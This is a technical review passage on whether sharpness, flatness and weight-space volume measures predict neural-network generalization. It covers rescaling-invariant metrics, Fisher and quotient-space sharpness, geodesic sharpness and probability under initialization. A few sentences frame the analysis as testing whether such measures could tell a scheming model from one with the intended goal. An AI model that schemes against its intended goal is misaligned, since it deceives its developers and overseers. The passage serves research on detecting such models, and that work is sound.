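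These models might have been too large, or too far from a minimum, for sharpness to predict test error. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore trained 200 ResNet-18 networks (a standard convolutional design) and 200 small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, and kept only those with at most 1 percent training error. Among ResNets trained with the same kind of augmentation, sharpness correlated strongly with test error. Across all the ResNets, the correlation was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on the version of the measure. For the transformers without logit normalization, it was −0.68. None of the twelve definitions of sharpness they tried supported either hypothesis. The symmetries of attention may explain part of the failure in transformers, but they can't explain the failure in ResNets, which have no attention.

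One explanation is that sharpness tracks the learning rate. In both kinds of network, and in the CLIP models, higher learning rates went with lower adaptive sharpness. Ordinary sharpness behaves similarly, since training with large steps cannot settle at sharp minima. Whether flat models generalize well then depends on what a high learning rate does in the given task. It often helps when training a ResNet from scratch. When fine-tuning CLIP, it overwrites features learned from far more varied data, so the flatter models do worse on shifted images.

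### Invariant measures that disagree

Andriushchenko and colleagues also show that rescaling invariance leaves several measures to choose from. Their example is the diagonal linear network, which amounts to many two-weight networks side by side, each with its own input:

f(x) = u1v1x1 + … + udvdxd.

We assume the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, and write βᵢ for uᵢvᵢ. If each weight's step is proportional to the weight, half the adaptive trace is the sum of the βᵢ². Steps proportional to √(|uᵢ|/|vᵢ|) for uᵢ and √(|vᵢ|/|uᵢ|) for vᵢ are just as invariant, but they make half the trace the sum of the |βᵢ|. The largest eigenvalue for these steps gives a third measure, the largest |βᵢ|.

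The three measures can rank functions differently:

| Function (β1, β2) | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values | Largest absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0.1) | 9.01 | 3.1 | 3 |
| (2, 2) | 8 | 4 | 2 |

The sum of absolute values predicts generalization well when only a few inputs matter, and the largest absolute value is a better predictor when all inputs matter about equally. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 such networks on a task with 200 inputs, 90 percent of them irrelevant. The measure suited to the task reached a rank correlation of about 0.8 with test loss, but the average and worst-case measures could rank the networks in opposite orders. Choosing the right measure therefore requires knowing what kind of function suits the data, which for learned goals would mean already knowing what the measure is meant to reveal.

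### Rényi sharpness

*Rényi Sharpness* takes a different approach and ignores the size of the curvatures altogether. Let pᵢ be the eigenvalues of one layer's Hessian, divided by their sum. The measure is the negative of their Rényi entropy,

(1/(1 − α)) · log(p1^α + … + pn^α),

where the order α is a positive number other than 1. The entropy is highest when all the eigenvalues are equal, so a layer counts as sharp when a few directions have most of the curvature. A larger α gives more weight to the largest eigenvalues.

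In the two-weight network, each layer has a single eigenvalue, so p1 = 1 and the measure is zero for every c, which means it fails the discrimination test. Rescaling a whole layer leaves the measure unchanged, but rescaling a single unit can change it. For example, suppose a network has two hidden units that each feed their own output, and all weights equal 1. The first layer's eigenvalues are 1 and 1, and their entropy of order 2 is 0.69. Multiplying one unit's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 changes the eigenvalues to 0.01 and 1 and lowers the entropy to 0.02.

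The experimental results for Rényi sharpness look much better than these examples suggest. It correlated strongly and consistently with generalization for ResNets and vision transformers on three small image datasets, and also for the 56 ImageNet transformers and the 72 CLIP models. The other measures, including adaptive sharpness, did worse in all of these tests.

Two features of the design weaken the comparison with the earlier study. First, the new tests use the generalization gap, whereas Andriushchenko and colleagues mainly used test error, and the two can behave very differently. In one TinyImageNet experiment, data augmentation cut the gap in accuracy from 49.6 to 20.0 percentage points but raised test accuracy only from 50.3 to 50.8 percent. Second, the researchers chose α from a grid of 37 values to give the highest correlation. They gave adaptive sharpness a similar advantage by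 choosing its radius from 13 values, and they found that α = 0.5 and α = 1.5 work well across tasks. Even so, a correlation chosen this way overstates how well the measure would predict the ranking of new models.

The theory doesn't explain the results either. The paper's generalization bounds are based on the log-determinant of a layer's Hessian, and a higher value makes the bound looser. But when the researchers computed this quantity for whole networks, it correlated negatively with the generalization gap in all six tasks, with coefficients between −0.20 and −0.61.

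### Sharp networks that generalize well

Mason-Williams and colleagues argue that sharpness reflects what kind of function a network has learned, and that a good function may need a sharp minimum. They trained networks under several conditions, with ten random seeds for each. Networks with the same seed started from the same weights and saw the data in the same order in every condition. Besides relative flatness, computed for the last layer, they used the Fisher–Rao norm, which measures how quickly the loss on individual examples changes when all the weights grow by the same percentage. These are the averages for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

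| Training | Test accuracy | Relative flatness (high = sharp) | Fisher–Rao norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.0% | 35 | 0.03 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 60 | 0.07 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 75 | 0.11 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 2,903 | 3.9 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 4,971 | 5.6 |

The sharpest networks were the most accurate. They were also better calibrated (their confidence matched their accuracy more closely) and more robust to corrupted images. Even SAM, designed to find flat minima, led to sharper ones by these measures.

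Yet flatter networks did better when only the batch size and learning rate changed. Across four baselines without augmentation, relative flatness (lower values mean flatter) fell from 34.6 to 27.9, 16.6 and 8.8, while accuracy rose from 72.0 percent to 76.7, 83.8 and 85.0. Andriushchenko and colleagues had also found a clear link among ResNets trained in similar ways but none across different ways of training. Mason-Williams and colleagues describe this pattern as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

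A smaller experiment supports their interpretation. They trained networks to separate points on two concentric circles and moved the circles closer together. Every network classified all the test points correctly, but both measures of sharpness rose as the gap narrowed. A sharp minimum can therefore accompany a tight boundary between classes even when the network has not memorized the training examples.

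The scale of the output scores is another possible explanation for the results in the table. The baseline networks labeled every training image correctly and reached a training loss of about 0.0001, where cross-entropy has almost no slope or curvature. The augmented networks labeled about 99 percent of their training images correctly. Each misclassified image has a loss of at least 0.69, so their training loss was at least 0.007. In the two-weight classifier, raising the loss from 0.0001 to 0.007 increases the adaptive trace about twentyfold without changing any predicted label. Augmentation increased relative flatness about 84-fold, so differences in confidence could account for much, though perhaps not all, of the rise. Mason-Williams and colleagues leave the causal question open. Repeating their measurements with logit normalization would help separate the two explanations.

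## Flatness defined with an explicit metric or on symmetry classes

Every measure of flatness compares a rise in the loss with the length of a step, so it depends on how one measures length. Ordinary sharpness uses Euclidean distance, and adaptive sharpness uses percentage changes. Each is an example of a metric, a rule that assigns a length to every small change in the weights. We can write a metric as a matrix G, which may vary from point to point, such that a small change δ has squared length δᵀGδ. For Euclidean distance, G is the identity matrix. For percentage changes in the two-weight network, G has 1/θ1² and 1/θ2² on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the squared length is

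dθ1²/θ1² + dθ2²/θ2²,

where dθ1 and dθ2 are small changes in the two weights. We call this the relative metric.

Stating the metric explicitly makes flatness independent of coordinates. If the metric is also invariant under the symmetries, all equivalent weights have the same flatness. But many metrics are invariant in this way, and using different ones can reverse the flatness ranking of the same functions.

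### The Hessian relative to a metric

Kristiadi and colleagues argue that flatness depends on the choice of coordinates because researchers leave the metric out of their formulas. Omitting it makes no difference in the original weight coordinates, where the Euclidean metric is the identity matrix. After a change of coordinates, a different matrix is needed to give the same lengths, but researchers usually still use the identity.

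Their repair replaces the Hessian H with G⁻¹H and transforms both matrices when the coordinates change. Suppose new parameters η describe the old ones through θ = g(η), and let J be the matrix of derivatives of g. A small change dη in the new parameters corresponds to J·dη in the old ones. For the two descriptions to agree on its length, the metric must become JᵀGJ. The Hessian at a minimum becomes JᵀHJ, as before. The new product is therefore

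(JᵀGJ)⁻¹(JᵀHJ) = J⁻¹G⁻¹(Jᵀ)⁻¹JᵀHJ = J⁻¹(G⁻¹H)J.

Multiplying a matrix by J⁻¹ on the left and J on the right preserves its eigenvalues, and therefore its trace and determinant. The largest eigenvalue of G⁻¹H is the maximum, over all directions d, of dᵀHd/dᵀGd, which is the curvature along d per unit of squared length.

In the two-weight network, the change of units η1 = θ1/10 and η2 = 10θ2 raised the trace of the Hessian at the weights (1, 1) from 2 to 100.01. In the new units, the Hessian and the Euclidean metric on θ both have 100 and 0.01 on their diagonals. Dividing the Hessian's diagonal entries by the metric's gives 1 and 1, so the trace is 2 again.

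The same method corrects adaptive sharpness when a model stores θ1 as η = θ1 − 1. At (10, 0.1), using percentage changes in η gave a trace of 1.81 instead of 2. If we convert the relative metric on θ1 to the coordinate η, a change dη has squared length dη²/(η + 1)², and the trace is 2.

The derivation requires only that G have an inverse. Kristiadi and colleagues accept any positive-definite matrix, one that gives every nonzero change a positive length. They make the same point about natural gradient descent, a training method that measures steps by their effect on the network's predictions. In the limit of small steps, gradient descent with any metric follows a path that doesn't depend on the coordinates, as long as one transforms the metric correctly. Researchers often recommend natural gradient descent for this property, but independence from coordinates is no reason to prefer one metric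 to another.

Specifying a metric also doesn't remove the effect of symmetries. With the Euclidean metric, the trace is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1) in every coordinate system. To pass the orbit test as well, the metric has to give small changes the same length before and after a symmetry is applied. A symmetry turns a small change δ at one weight setting into Dδ at an equivalent setting, where D is the symmetry's matrix of derivatives. If δ and Dδ always have the same length, then by the algebra above, with D in place of J, G⁻¹H has the same eigenvalues at both settings. Rescaling multiplies a weight and any change in it by the same number, so the relative metric meets this condition. It gives the function c·x a trace of 2c² everywhere on the hyperbola. The Euclidean metric meets the condition for permutations and rotations, but not for rescaling.

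### The Fisher information as the metric

The Fisher information matrix is the most popular choice for G. It measures the size of a step by how much the step changes the network's predictions, where each prediction is a probability distribution over possible outputs. For a small change δ, the squared length δᵀGδ is about twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions before and after the change. Symmetries don't change the predictions, so this metric meets the condition for the orbit test.

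*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) measures sharpness by the trace of G⁻¹H with this metric, and supports the choice with Čencov's theorem. By this theorem, the Fisher metric is, up to a constant factor, the only metric on a space of probability distributions that stays the same when a summary that loses no relevant information replaces the data. This is a better reason for the choice than coordinate independence, because it singles out one metric.

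But the theorem is about distributions, whereas flatness is defined on weights. In a network with more weights than it needs, some changes to the weights leave every prediction the same. The Fisher matrix gives these changes a length of zero, so it has no inverse and G⁻¹H doesn't exist. In the two-weight network, suppose the prediction is a normal distribution with mean θ2θ1x and variance one. The Fisher matrix then has θ2² and θ1² on its diagonal and θ1θ2 off the diagonal. Its determinant is zero because a step along the hyperbola doesn't change the prediction. *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* (Wang and Wang, 2026) describes the same degeneracy along the symmetries of attention.

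A common workaround is the pseudoinverse, which inverts the matrix in the directions where it isn't zero and ignores the others. It makes the measure computable, but at an exact fit it also makes it useless. For half the mean squared error on n examples, the Hessian is

H = (1/n) · Σᵢ [ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ + (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)·∇²f(xᵢ) ],

where ∇f and ∇²f are the first and second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. When the network fits every example, the errors f(xᵢ) − yᵢ are zero and only the first term remains. With normal predictions of variance one, that term is also the Fisher matrix on the training inputs. So G equals H, and the trace of the pseudoinverse times H is the rank of H, the number of its nonzero eigenvalues. (A different variance multiplies this by a constant.)

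In the two-weight network, the rank is 1 for every nonzero c, so x and 5x are equally sharp. In a large network with one output, the gradients on different examples are usually linearly independent, so the rank is the number of training examples. A schemer and a model with the intended goal that both fit 1,000 examples exactly would then each have a sharpness of 1,000. Averaging the Fisher matrix over other inputs as well would break the equality, but the measure would then depend on how the network's gradients on the training inputs compare with its gradients on other inputs, and would no longer measure how curved the minimum is.

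### Fisher sharpness in practice

Researchers usually damp the Fisher matrix by adding a small constant λ to its diagonal. Kristiadi and colleagues point out that the damped matrix no longer measures distance between predictions. Damping also breaks invariance. In the two-weight network with c = 1 and λ = 1, the damped trace is 0.67 at (1, 1) and 0.99 at (10, 0.1). When λ is much larger than the entries of the Fisher matrix, the measure is approximately the ordinary trace divided by λ.

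Ahmed and colleagues use damping and also drop everything off the diagonal, so their estimate is

Σᵢ Hᵢᵢ / (Gᵢᵢ + λ).

They acknowledge that this estimate is only approximately invariant under rescaling. It has a further problem in ReLU networks trained with cross-entropy, such as the one they used for the MNIST handwritten digits. As long as no unit switches on or off, the outputs of such a network are a linear function of any single weight, so each diagonal entry of the Hessian equals the corresponding entry of the Fisher matrix on the same inputs. With exact matrices and no damping, the formula would therefore reduce to counting the weights that affect the output.

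Their reported values vary far too much to be such a count. On MNIST, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased Fisher sharpness from 388 to 71,656, while test accuracy fell from 98.5 to 97.7 percent. The ordinary trace rose almost in proportion, from 0.8 to 143.7. In all the MNIST runs, Fisher sharpness stayed at about 500 times the ordinary trace, even as the trace ranged from 0.4 to 176. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the proportionality to a Fisher matrix that is similar in all directions, but this doesn't explain why the ratio stays the same throughout training. A damping constant of about 0.002 would explain the fixed ratio if the Fisher entries were much smaller than that. The only damping constant they report is one millionth, for a related measurement, so the cause is unclear. Whatever the cause, the MNIST results can't show that the Fisher metric predicts generalization better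 than the Euclidean one.

In the CIFAR-10 results, accuracy didn't consistently rise or fall with Fisher sharpness. A batch size of 128 gave higher accuracy than 32 (80.3 compared with 77.3 percent), although its minima were three times as sharp. When only the learning rate varied, the run with the lowest sharpness had the lowest accuracy, 60.9 percent. Ahmed and colleagues say that this run failed to converge.

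Their theory doesn't fill the gap. It assumes both that the Fisher matrix is positive definite and that the training loss is zero. Cross-entropy would reach zero only if the network gave every correct label a probability of 1. Because that is the maximum, the slope there is zero, so the Fisher matrix on the training inputs would be zero rather than positive definite. They also derive the probability that SGD ends near a given minimum, and conclude that SGD favors low Fisher sharpness. But this probability is proportional to 1/√(det H), and they acknowledge that it depends only on H and that they introduce the Fisher matrix by rewriting the expression algebraically. Finally, they describe their generalization bound as increasing with sharpness, but sharpness is in the denominator, so the guarantee is better for sharper minima.

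### Treating each orbit as one point

Part of the problem with the Fisher matrix comes from directions that don't change the function. We can remove the directions that come from symmetries by working in the quotient space, where each orbit is a single point. For the two-weight network with positive weights, the quotient space is a half-line with one point for each value of c.

At any weight setting, the vertical directions run along the orbit, and the horizontal directions are perpendicular to it under the chosen metric. In the two-weight network, a vertical step raises one weight by 1 percent and lowers the other by 1 percent. Under the relative metric, a horizontal step raises or lowers both weights by the same percentage. For example, the step (0.1, 0.001) is horizontal at (10, 0.1).

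A length in the quotient space is the length of the corresponding horizontal step. This is well defined only if the step has the same length wherever on the orbit it starts, which is also the condition for the orbit test. Under the Euclidean metric, the horizontal step from the function x to 1.01x has a length of about 0.007 at (1, 1) and 0.001 at (10, 0.1), so this metric gives no definite distance on the quotient space. Under the relative metric, the step's length is about 0.007 at both points.

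Computing the trace doesn't require building the quotient space. The loss has no curvature in the vertical directions at a minimum of the loss, so for an invariant metric the trace of the Hessian on the quotient space equals the trace of G⁻¹H in the original weights. In the two-weight network, changing the product of the weights from c to c + dc has squared length dc²/(2c²), and the second derivative of the loss with respect to c is 1. The trace on the quotient space is therefore 1 divided by 1/(2c²), which is 2c², as before.

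The construction works only where the orbits are well behaved. For networks with one hidden layer, Dong and Cheng restrict it to a regular set, which excludes networks with duplicate units or units whose incoming or outgoing weights are zero. Many of the excluded networks are simple by most standards, such as one in which training has switched off unneeded units. In the two-weight network, the excluded function is f(x) = 0, for which at least one weight is zero and the relative metric is undefined.

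Dong and Cheng also propose a metric for the quotient space that measures a step by how much it changes the network's outputs on the training inputs. On the regular set, given enough inputs, only steps along the orbit have zero length, so the metric is positive definite on the quotient space and has an inverse there. But at an exact fit with squared error, the Hessian on the quotient space again equals the metric, so its trace with respect to the metric is the dimension of the space and doesn't distinguish between functions that fit exactly. For a ReLU network with m hidden units, d inputs and no biases, the dimension is m·d.

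### Geodesic sharpness

da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, developed a measure on the quotient space for transformers. Adaptive sharpness doesn't correct for the matrix symmetries of attention, which make half of the weights redundant in a layer with a single head as wide as the model. Da Silva and colleagues suspected that this was why adaptive sharpness had failed to predict generalization in transformers in the 2023 tests.

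They use two metrics. For a query matrix Q and a key matrix K, the first is

tr( (QQᵀ)⁻¹ dQ dQᵀ ) + tr( (KKᵀ)⁻¹ dK dKᵀ ),

where dQ and dK are small changes in the matrices. If both matrices have a single entry, this is the relative metric of the two-weight network, and we use the same name for the general form. The second metric is

tr( KKᵀ dQ dQᵀ ) + tr( QQᵀ dK dKᵀ ).

We call it the product metric because it adds the squared sizes of Kᵀ·dQ and dKᵀ·Q, the changes that the steps dQ and dK make to the product KᵀQ. In the two-weight network, it is θ2²dθ1² + θ1²dθ2². Inserting a matrix and its inverse leaves both metrics unchanged.

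Worst-case sharpness also needs a ball of nearby weights. Da Silva and colleagues build this ball from geodesics, which replace straight lines when the metric varies from point to point. Each geodesic starts at the trained weights with a horizontal velocity of length at most ρ and runs for one unit of time. Geodesic sharpness is the largest rise in the loss between the two ends of any such geodesic, averaged over batches of training data.

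In the two-weight network with the relative metric, both weights grow or shrink exponentially at the same rate along a geodesic, so a geodesic of length ρ takes the function c·x to c·e^(√2ρ)·x or c·e^(−√2ρ)·x. With c = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the largest rise in the loss is 0.0115 at every point of the hyperbola. A straight step of the same length gives 0.0107, which is the adaptive sharpness. In general, geodesic sharpness becomes adaptive sharpness when straight steps replace geodesics and the metric is chosen to match.

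For attention, neither metric has a known formula for its geodesics, so da Silva and colleagues add a quadratic correction to the straight step. They report that this correction is crucial for recovering a correlation with generalization. The method also assumes that the query and key matrices have full rank, which trained matrices may not quite satisfy, so they add a small constant to products such as QQᵀ. They found that the constant did not affect the results as long as it was small enough. For layers without these matrix symmetries, they use adaptive sharpness.

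### A correlation that changes sign

They tested the measure on three groups of networks like those in the 2023 tests: 50 diagonal linear networks on a task where few inputs matter, the same 72 versions of CLIP, and 35 copies of BERT fine-tuned on the same sentence task. They computed sharpness on 2,048 ImageNet training images for CLIP and 1,024 training examples for BERT. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation between sharpness and the generalization gap. The gap was the difference between test and training error for CLIP, and the test loss for the diagonal networks.

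| Networks | Adaptive sharpness | Geodesic, relative metric | Geodesic, product metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal linear | −0.68 | −0.83 | −0.86 |
| CLIP on ImageNet | −0.41 | −0.71 | −0.70 |
| BERT on sentence pairs | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

Geodesic sharpness correlated more strongly than adaptive sharpness in every row. With 35 models, unrelated rankings would typically give correlations within about 0.12 of zero, so the two geodesic results for BERT are probably not due to chance. Accounting for the symmetries of attention seems to reveal a relation that adaptive sharpness misses.

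But the relation changes direction. Flatter models had smaller gaps among the BERT copies, while the correlation of −0.71 among the CLIP models means that the sharper model had the smaller gap in about 85 percent of pairs. Da Silva and colleagues don't know what determines the sign, and they say this limits the measure's use for prediction. On a new task, one would need test results for some models before knowing whether to prefer flat or sharp ones.

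The diagonal networks suggest one reason for a negative sign. At an exact fit with uncorrelated inputs, their geodesic sharpness with the relative metric is proportional to the largest βᵢ², where βᵢ is the network's coefficient on input i. When few inputs matter, a network that uses only those inputs has a few large coefficients, so it is sharper than one that spreads its coefficients over irrelevant inputs. The sign would then depend on what kind of function suits the task.

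The BERT result also has limited relevance to schemers. The 2023 tests used sentences designed to defeat shortcuts, but da Silva and colleagues used the gap on ordinary test sentences, where the copies did almost equally well. Their result therefore doesn't show whether geodesic sharpness can identify the copies that rely on shortcuts.

### Quotient flatness and the batch size

The experiments relate sharpness to generalization but don't show why training would find flat points of the quotient space. Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, gives a chain of theorems linking the stability of training to performance on new data. Quotient flatness, written F, is the trace of the Hessian of half the mean squared error on the quotient space. Despite the name, a high value means a sharp minimum. The theory allows any fixed metric on the quotient space and doesn't specify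 which to use.

When the fit is exact, only the first term of the Hessian remains, as in the Fisher case. If aᵢ is the gradient of the output on example i, computed on the quotient space, then F is the average of ‖aᵢ‖² over the examples. With the relative metric, the two-weight network has F = 2c².

The main theorem says that if training is stable at an exact fit, then

F ≤ 2B/η,

where B is the batch size and η the learning rate. The proof looks at a small displacement ξ from the minimum. One step of SGD on the quotient space changes it to (I − ηA)ξ, where I is the identity matrix and A is the average of aᵢaᵢᵀ over the batch. Stability means that the expected squared length of the displacement doesn't grow, whatever its direction. Adding up this condition over a full set of perpendicular directions gives

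η · E[tr(A²)] ≤ 2 · E[tr(A)],

where E is the average over random batches. The right side is 2F. On the left, tr(A²) is at least the sum of ‖aᵢ‖⁴ over the batch, divided by B², so its average is at least F²/B. Hence ηF²/B ≤ 2F, and dividing by F gives the bound. Small batches and large learning rates therefore force F to be small.

The theorem's bound is correct for a symmetry-respecting optimizer that measures its steps with the quotient metric, but most networks are trained with other methods. It can fail for ordinary SGD, which takes Euclidean steps in the weights, as the two-weight network shows. Let the inputs be 1 and −1, so that both examples give the same gradient, and let B = 1 and η = 0.1. The weights (√5, √5) compute 5x and have a Euclidean trace of 10. Ordinary SGD is stable there because the trace is below the usual step-size limit of 2/η = 20, yet F under the relative metric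 is 50, far above the theorem's maximum of 2B/η = 20. At the weights (10, 0.1), F is only 2, but ordinary SGD is unstable.

The next theorem connects F to how quickly the function changes with its input. At an exact fit, the average squared slope of the function at the training inputs is at most K·F. The constant K depends on the size of the first layer's weights in a chosen representative of the orbit, on the length of the shortest training input, and on a factor that compares ordinary gradients with quotient gradients. The mean squared error on new data is then at most

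2νε²(K·F + L²) + 4M²δ.

Here all but a fraction δ of new inputs must lie within a distance ε of a training input, and ν limits how many new inputs can cluster around any one training input. L limits how fast the target function changes, and M limits the size of the outputs. The network must also be exactly linear, up to a constant, within ε of each training input. Miyagawa notes that the first condition is restrictive for high-dimensional data, where small neighborhoods around the training inputs may contain few new inputs.

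The theorem allows any metric, so K can depend on the function in ways that F doesn't. With the product metric, F is 2 for every function c·x, although the squared slope is c². The inequality holds only because K must grow with c. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a function with a lower F is smoother unless K is about the same for the functions being compared.

Miyagawa tests the inequalities on very small networks. The first experiment used a two-layer ReLU network with 10 hidden units, trained on 25 examples with four inputs each. Of the 27 combinations of learning rate and batch size tried, 11 met the stability condition, and all 11 satisfied F ≤ 2B/η, as the theorem guarantees. In the second experiment, Miyagawa trained 32 networks with 6 to 40 hidden units. The 28 that fitted the data closely enough all had errors on new data below the bound. The new inputs came from within 0.15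 of the training inputs, so the covering condition held by construction. In the one run whose training Miyagawa plots, F rose as the network learned to fit the data. These results illustrate the theorems, but they don't show that F would rank large networks usefully. Miyagawa also says that links between flatness and generalization are difficult to reproduce in deep networks.

### Invariant metrics can support any ranking

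The relative and product metrics are both invariant under rescaling, but they assign different sharpness to the functions c·x. The sharpness is 2c² under the relative metric, so 5x is 25 times as sharp as x. The two functions are equally sharp under the product metric because, in the two-weight network, it is the relative metric multiplied by (θ1θ2)², or c².

Multiplying by c² again reverses the original order:

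| Metric | Sharpness of c·x | Sharpness of x | Sharpness of 5x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative metric | 2c² | 2 | 50 |
| Relative metric × c² (product metric) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Relative metric × c⁴ | 2/c² | 2 | 0.08 |

The factor c⁴ depends only on the product of the weights, which is constant on each orbit, so the third metric is as invariant as the first. It also passes the coordinate test, as every correctly transformed metric does, and the discrimination test for positive c. The first and third metrics thus pass all three tests, but they rank every pair of functions in opposite orders.

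The same construction works for any network. Given an invariant metric and a finite list of functions at minima where the trace of G⁻¹H is positive, we can give each function any positive sharpness we choose. We multiply the metric by a positive factor that depends only on the function and, at each function on the list, equals the old sharpness divided by the chosen one. The factor can vary smoothly between these functions. Multiplying a metric by a number divides G⁻¹H by that number, so each function gets its chosen sharpness. Dinh and colleagues showed that changes of coordinates can put minima in any order of flatness. An explicit metric prevents coordinate changes from affecting the order, but a different choice of metric can still produce any of the same orders.

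Even if nobody would use the metric with c⁴, da Silva and colleagues use the one with c², which already removes every difference between the functions in the two-weight network. They compare choosing a metric to choosing a preconditioner, which rescales an optimizer's steps, and report that the choice of metric hardly affects their results. This finding applies to the networks they tested. If those networks were not exactly at minima, it may also reflect the slope of the loss, which dominates the worst rise at small radii. For the diagonal networks, their formula for the product metric gives a sharpness proportional to the distance between the learned coefficients and the best-fitting ones. Sharpness here measures how well the network fits the data, not how simple the function is.

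A metric therefore needs a justification beyond invariance. Euclidean distance can be justified by the optimizer, but it fails the orbit test. Čencov's theorem justifies the Fisher metric, which gives all exact fits of the same rank the same score. Another metric could be justified by how well it predicts generalization, but on present evidence, even whether flatter minima generalize better or worse depends on the task. Without such a justification, finding that a schemer sits at a flatter minimum than a model with the intended goal establishes this only for the metric used, and another metric with the same invariances would make the schemer's minimum the sharper one.

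## Volume in weight space

Volume depends on how much each part of weight space counts, which is a separate choice from the metric. Plain volume counts every part equally, and by this measure the low-loss region around almost every minimum of a ReLU network has infinite volume. Measuring a region by its probability under a distribution over the weights avoids this, because no probability can exceed one. The usual choice is the initialization distribution, from which developers draw the weights before training.

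### The probability of a function

Suppose we draw both weights of the two-weight network from standard normal distributions, with mean zero and variance one. The network computes c·x whenever θ1θ2 = c, so the probability density of c adds up contributions from the whole hyperbola. If θ1 = t, then θ2 must equal c/t, and a small range dc of products corresponds to a range dc/|t| of θ2. Writing p for the normal density, we get

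density(c) = ∫ p(t)·p(c/t)·dt/|t| = K0(|c|)/π,

where K0 is a Bessel function that falls roughly exponentially when c is large. The density is 0.134 at c = 1 and 0.011 at c = 3, so it is about 12 times as high at c = 1. The strip where the loss is at most 0.01 has infinite area for both functions, but its probability is 0.038 for c = 1 and 0.003 for c = 3.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, define this quantity for any network. The probability of a function f is

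P(f) = ∫ 1[θ computes f]·p(θ) dθ,

where the bracket is 1 if the weights θ compute f and 0 otherwise. P(f) is the chance that a newly initialized network computes f before any training.

P(f) passes the orbit test because every weight setting that computes f contributes to the same total. This includes settings that no known symmetry connects, so we don't need a complete list of symmetries. P(f) also passes the coordinate test, provided that we transform the distribution along with the weights. If new parameters η describe the weights through θ = g(η), the density of η is p(g(η))·|det J|, where J is the matrix of derivatives of g. The determinant corrects for the way g stretches or shrinks volume, so every set of functions keeps its probability. In the two-weight network, P(f) also passes the discrimination test, since K0 has a different value for every positive c.

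Choosing a new distribution after changing coordinates, instead of carrying the original one along, can change which functions are more likely. Suppose we use the logarithms of positive weights as coordinates and draw these logarithms from standard normal distributions. Under the original distribution, the density at c = 0.01 is about 11 times the density at c = 1. Under the new one, the density at c = 0.01 is half the density at c = 1. The ranking reverses because we changed which weights we assume are likely, not just how we describe them.

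Ordinary choices of initialization also matter. If the two weights have standard deviations σ1 and σ2, the density of c is K0(|c|/(σ1σ2))/(πσ1σ2), so the comparison depends on the product σ1σ2:

| σ1σ2 | Density at c = 1 divided by density at c = 3 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92 |
| 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 1.8 |

Doubling σ1 and halving σ2 does not change the distribution over functions, because it only moves each draw of the weights along its orbit, where every point computes the same function. In a ReLU classifier without biases, the product of the standard deviations does not affect the distribution over predicted labels either, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number multiplies all the output scores by that number, which leaves the labels unchanged.

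When outputs are real numbers, any single function c·x has probability zero, so we have to compare small ranges of functions, and the ratio depends on how we choose their widths. The ratio of 12 compares ranges of equal width in c. If we instead compare all functions within 1 percent of x with all those within 1 percent of 3x, the second range is three times as wide and the ratio falls to 4. Mingard and colleagues avoid this choice by treating two networks as the same function if they assign the same labels to a fixed, finite set of inputs. Each function f then has a definite probability P(f), and −log₂ P(f) is the length in bits of its code when sender and receiver agree on the initialization distribution.

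### Permuted copies and spare units

Permuting a layer's hidden units leaves flatness and norm unchanged, but the permuted copies multiply the volume of weight space that computes a given function. A layer with 1,000 different hidden units has 1,000! orderings, or about 10^2567, and each is a separate weight setting for the same function. Initialization normally draws all the units of a layer from the same distribution, so the region around each copy is equally probable.

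This factor rarely changes the ranking of functions. If two functions each use 1,000 different units in the same layer, both have the same number of copies, so the factor cancels when we divide one probability by the other. The factor does matter when we compare networks of different widths, or an estimate for one copy with an estimate for all copies.

Duplicate and unused units can reduce the number of distinct copies. Swapping two identical units gives back the same weight setting, so a layer with 500 different units and 500 identical ones has only about 10^1433 distinct copies. Simple functions, which can leave units unused, still usually have more volume, because spare units leave some weights free to vary continuously without changing the function, and this adds more volume than the lost copies remove.

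A network with two hidden units and no biases shows how:

f(x) = a1·ReLU(w1x) + a2·ReLU(w2x).

To compute |x|, the network needs one positive and one negative incoming weight, and the product of each unit's incoming and outgoing weights must be 1 for the first unit and −1 for the second. A single unit is enough to compute ReLU(x), and if both incoming weights are positive, the only condition is that a1w1 + a2w2 = 1. If all four weights are drawn from standard normal distributions, the network is about 270 times as likely to have slopes within 0.01 of those of ReLU(x) on both sides of zero as it is to be equally close to |x|. For a tolerance of 0.001, the ratio is about 2,600.

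Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extend this idea to deep ReLU networks. They consider a learner that picks weights uniformly at random from all those within fixed bounds that fit n training examples to a set precision. Suppose a small network of width w and depth d could explain the data, but the learner uses a larger one of width W and depth D. The large network can compute the same function by using w units in each layer and ignoring the rest. Only the weights into the used units have to be near particular values, and there are roughly wWD of them. If each must lie in an interval covering a fraction 1/q of its allowed range, the weight settings that copy the small network fill at least about q^(−wWD) of the space.

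Networks that generalize badly have to fit the training data by luck. A network that is wrong on a fraction t of inputs fits n random examples with probability (1 − t)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−tn). On average, then, the badly generalizing networks that fit the data fill at most e^(−tn) of the space. Once tn is well above wWD·ln q, the copies of the small network have far more volume, and a random choice will almost certainly have an error below t. For a general small network, ln q grows in proportion to its depth, so the error is at most about

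wdWD/n,

up to logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the number of inputs and outputs.

The large network has about W²D weights, so with w = 10 and W = 1,000, only a hundredth of them have to be near particular values. The result is much weaker when some training labels are wrong. If a fraction ε of them is wrong, the guaranteed error is of order Wε, so with W = 1,000 the guarantee is informative only if ε is below about one in 1,000. The theorem also concerns random choice rather than gradient descent. It shows why functions that need few units occupy so much volume, but not that training finds them for this reason.

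### What aligning units reveals

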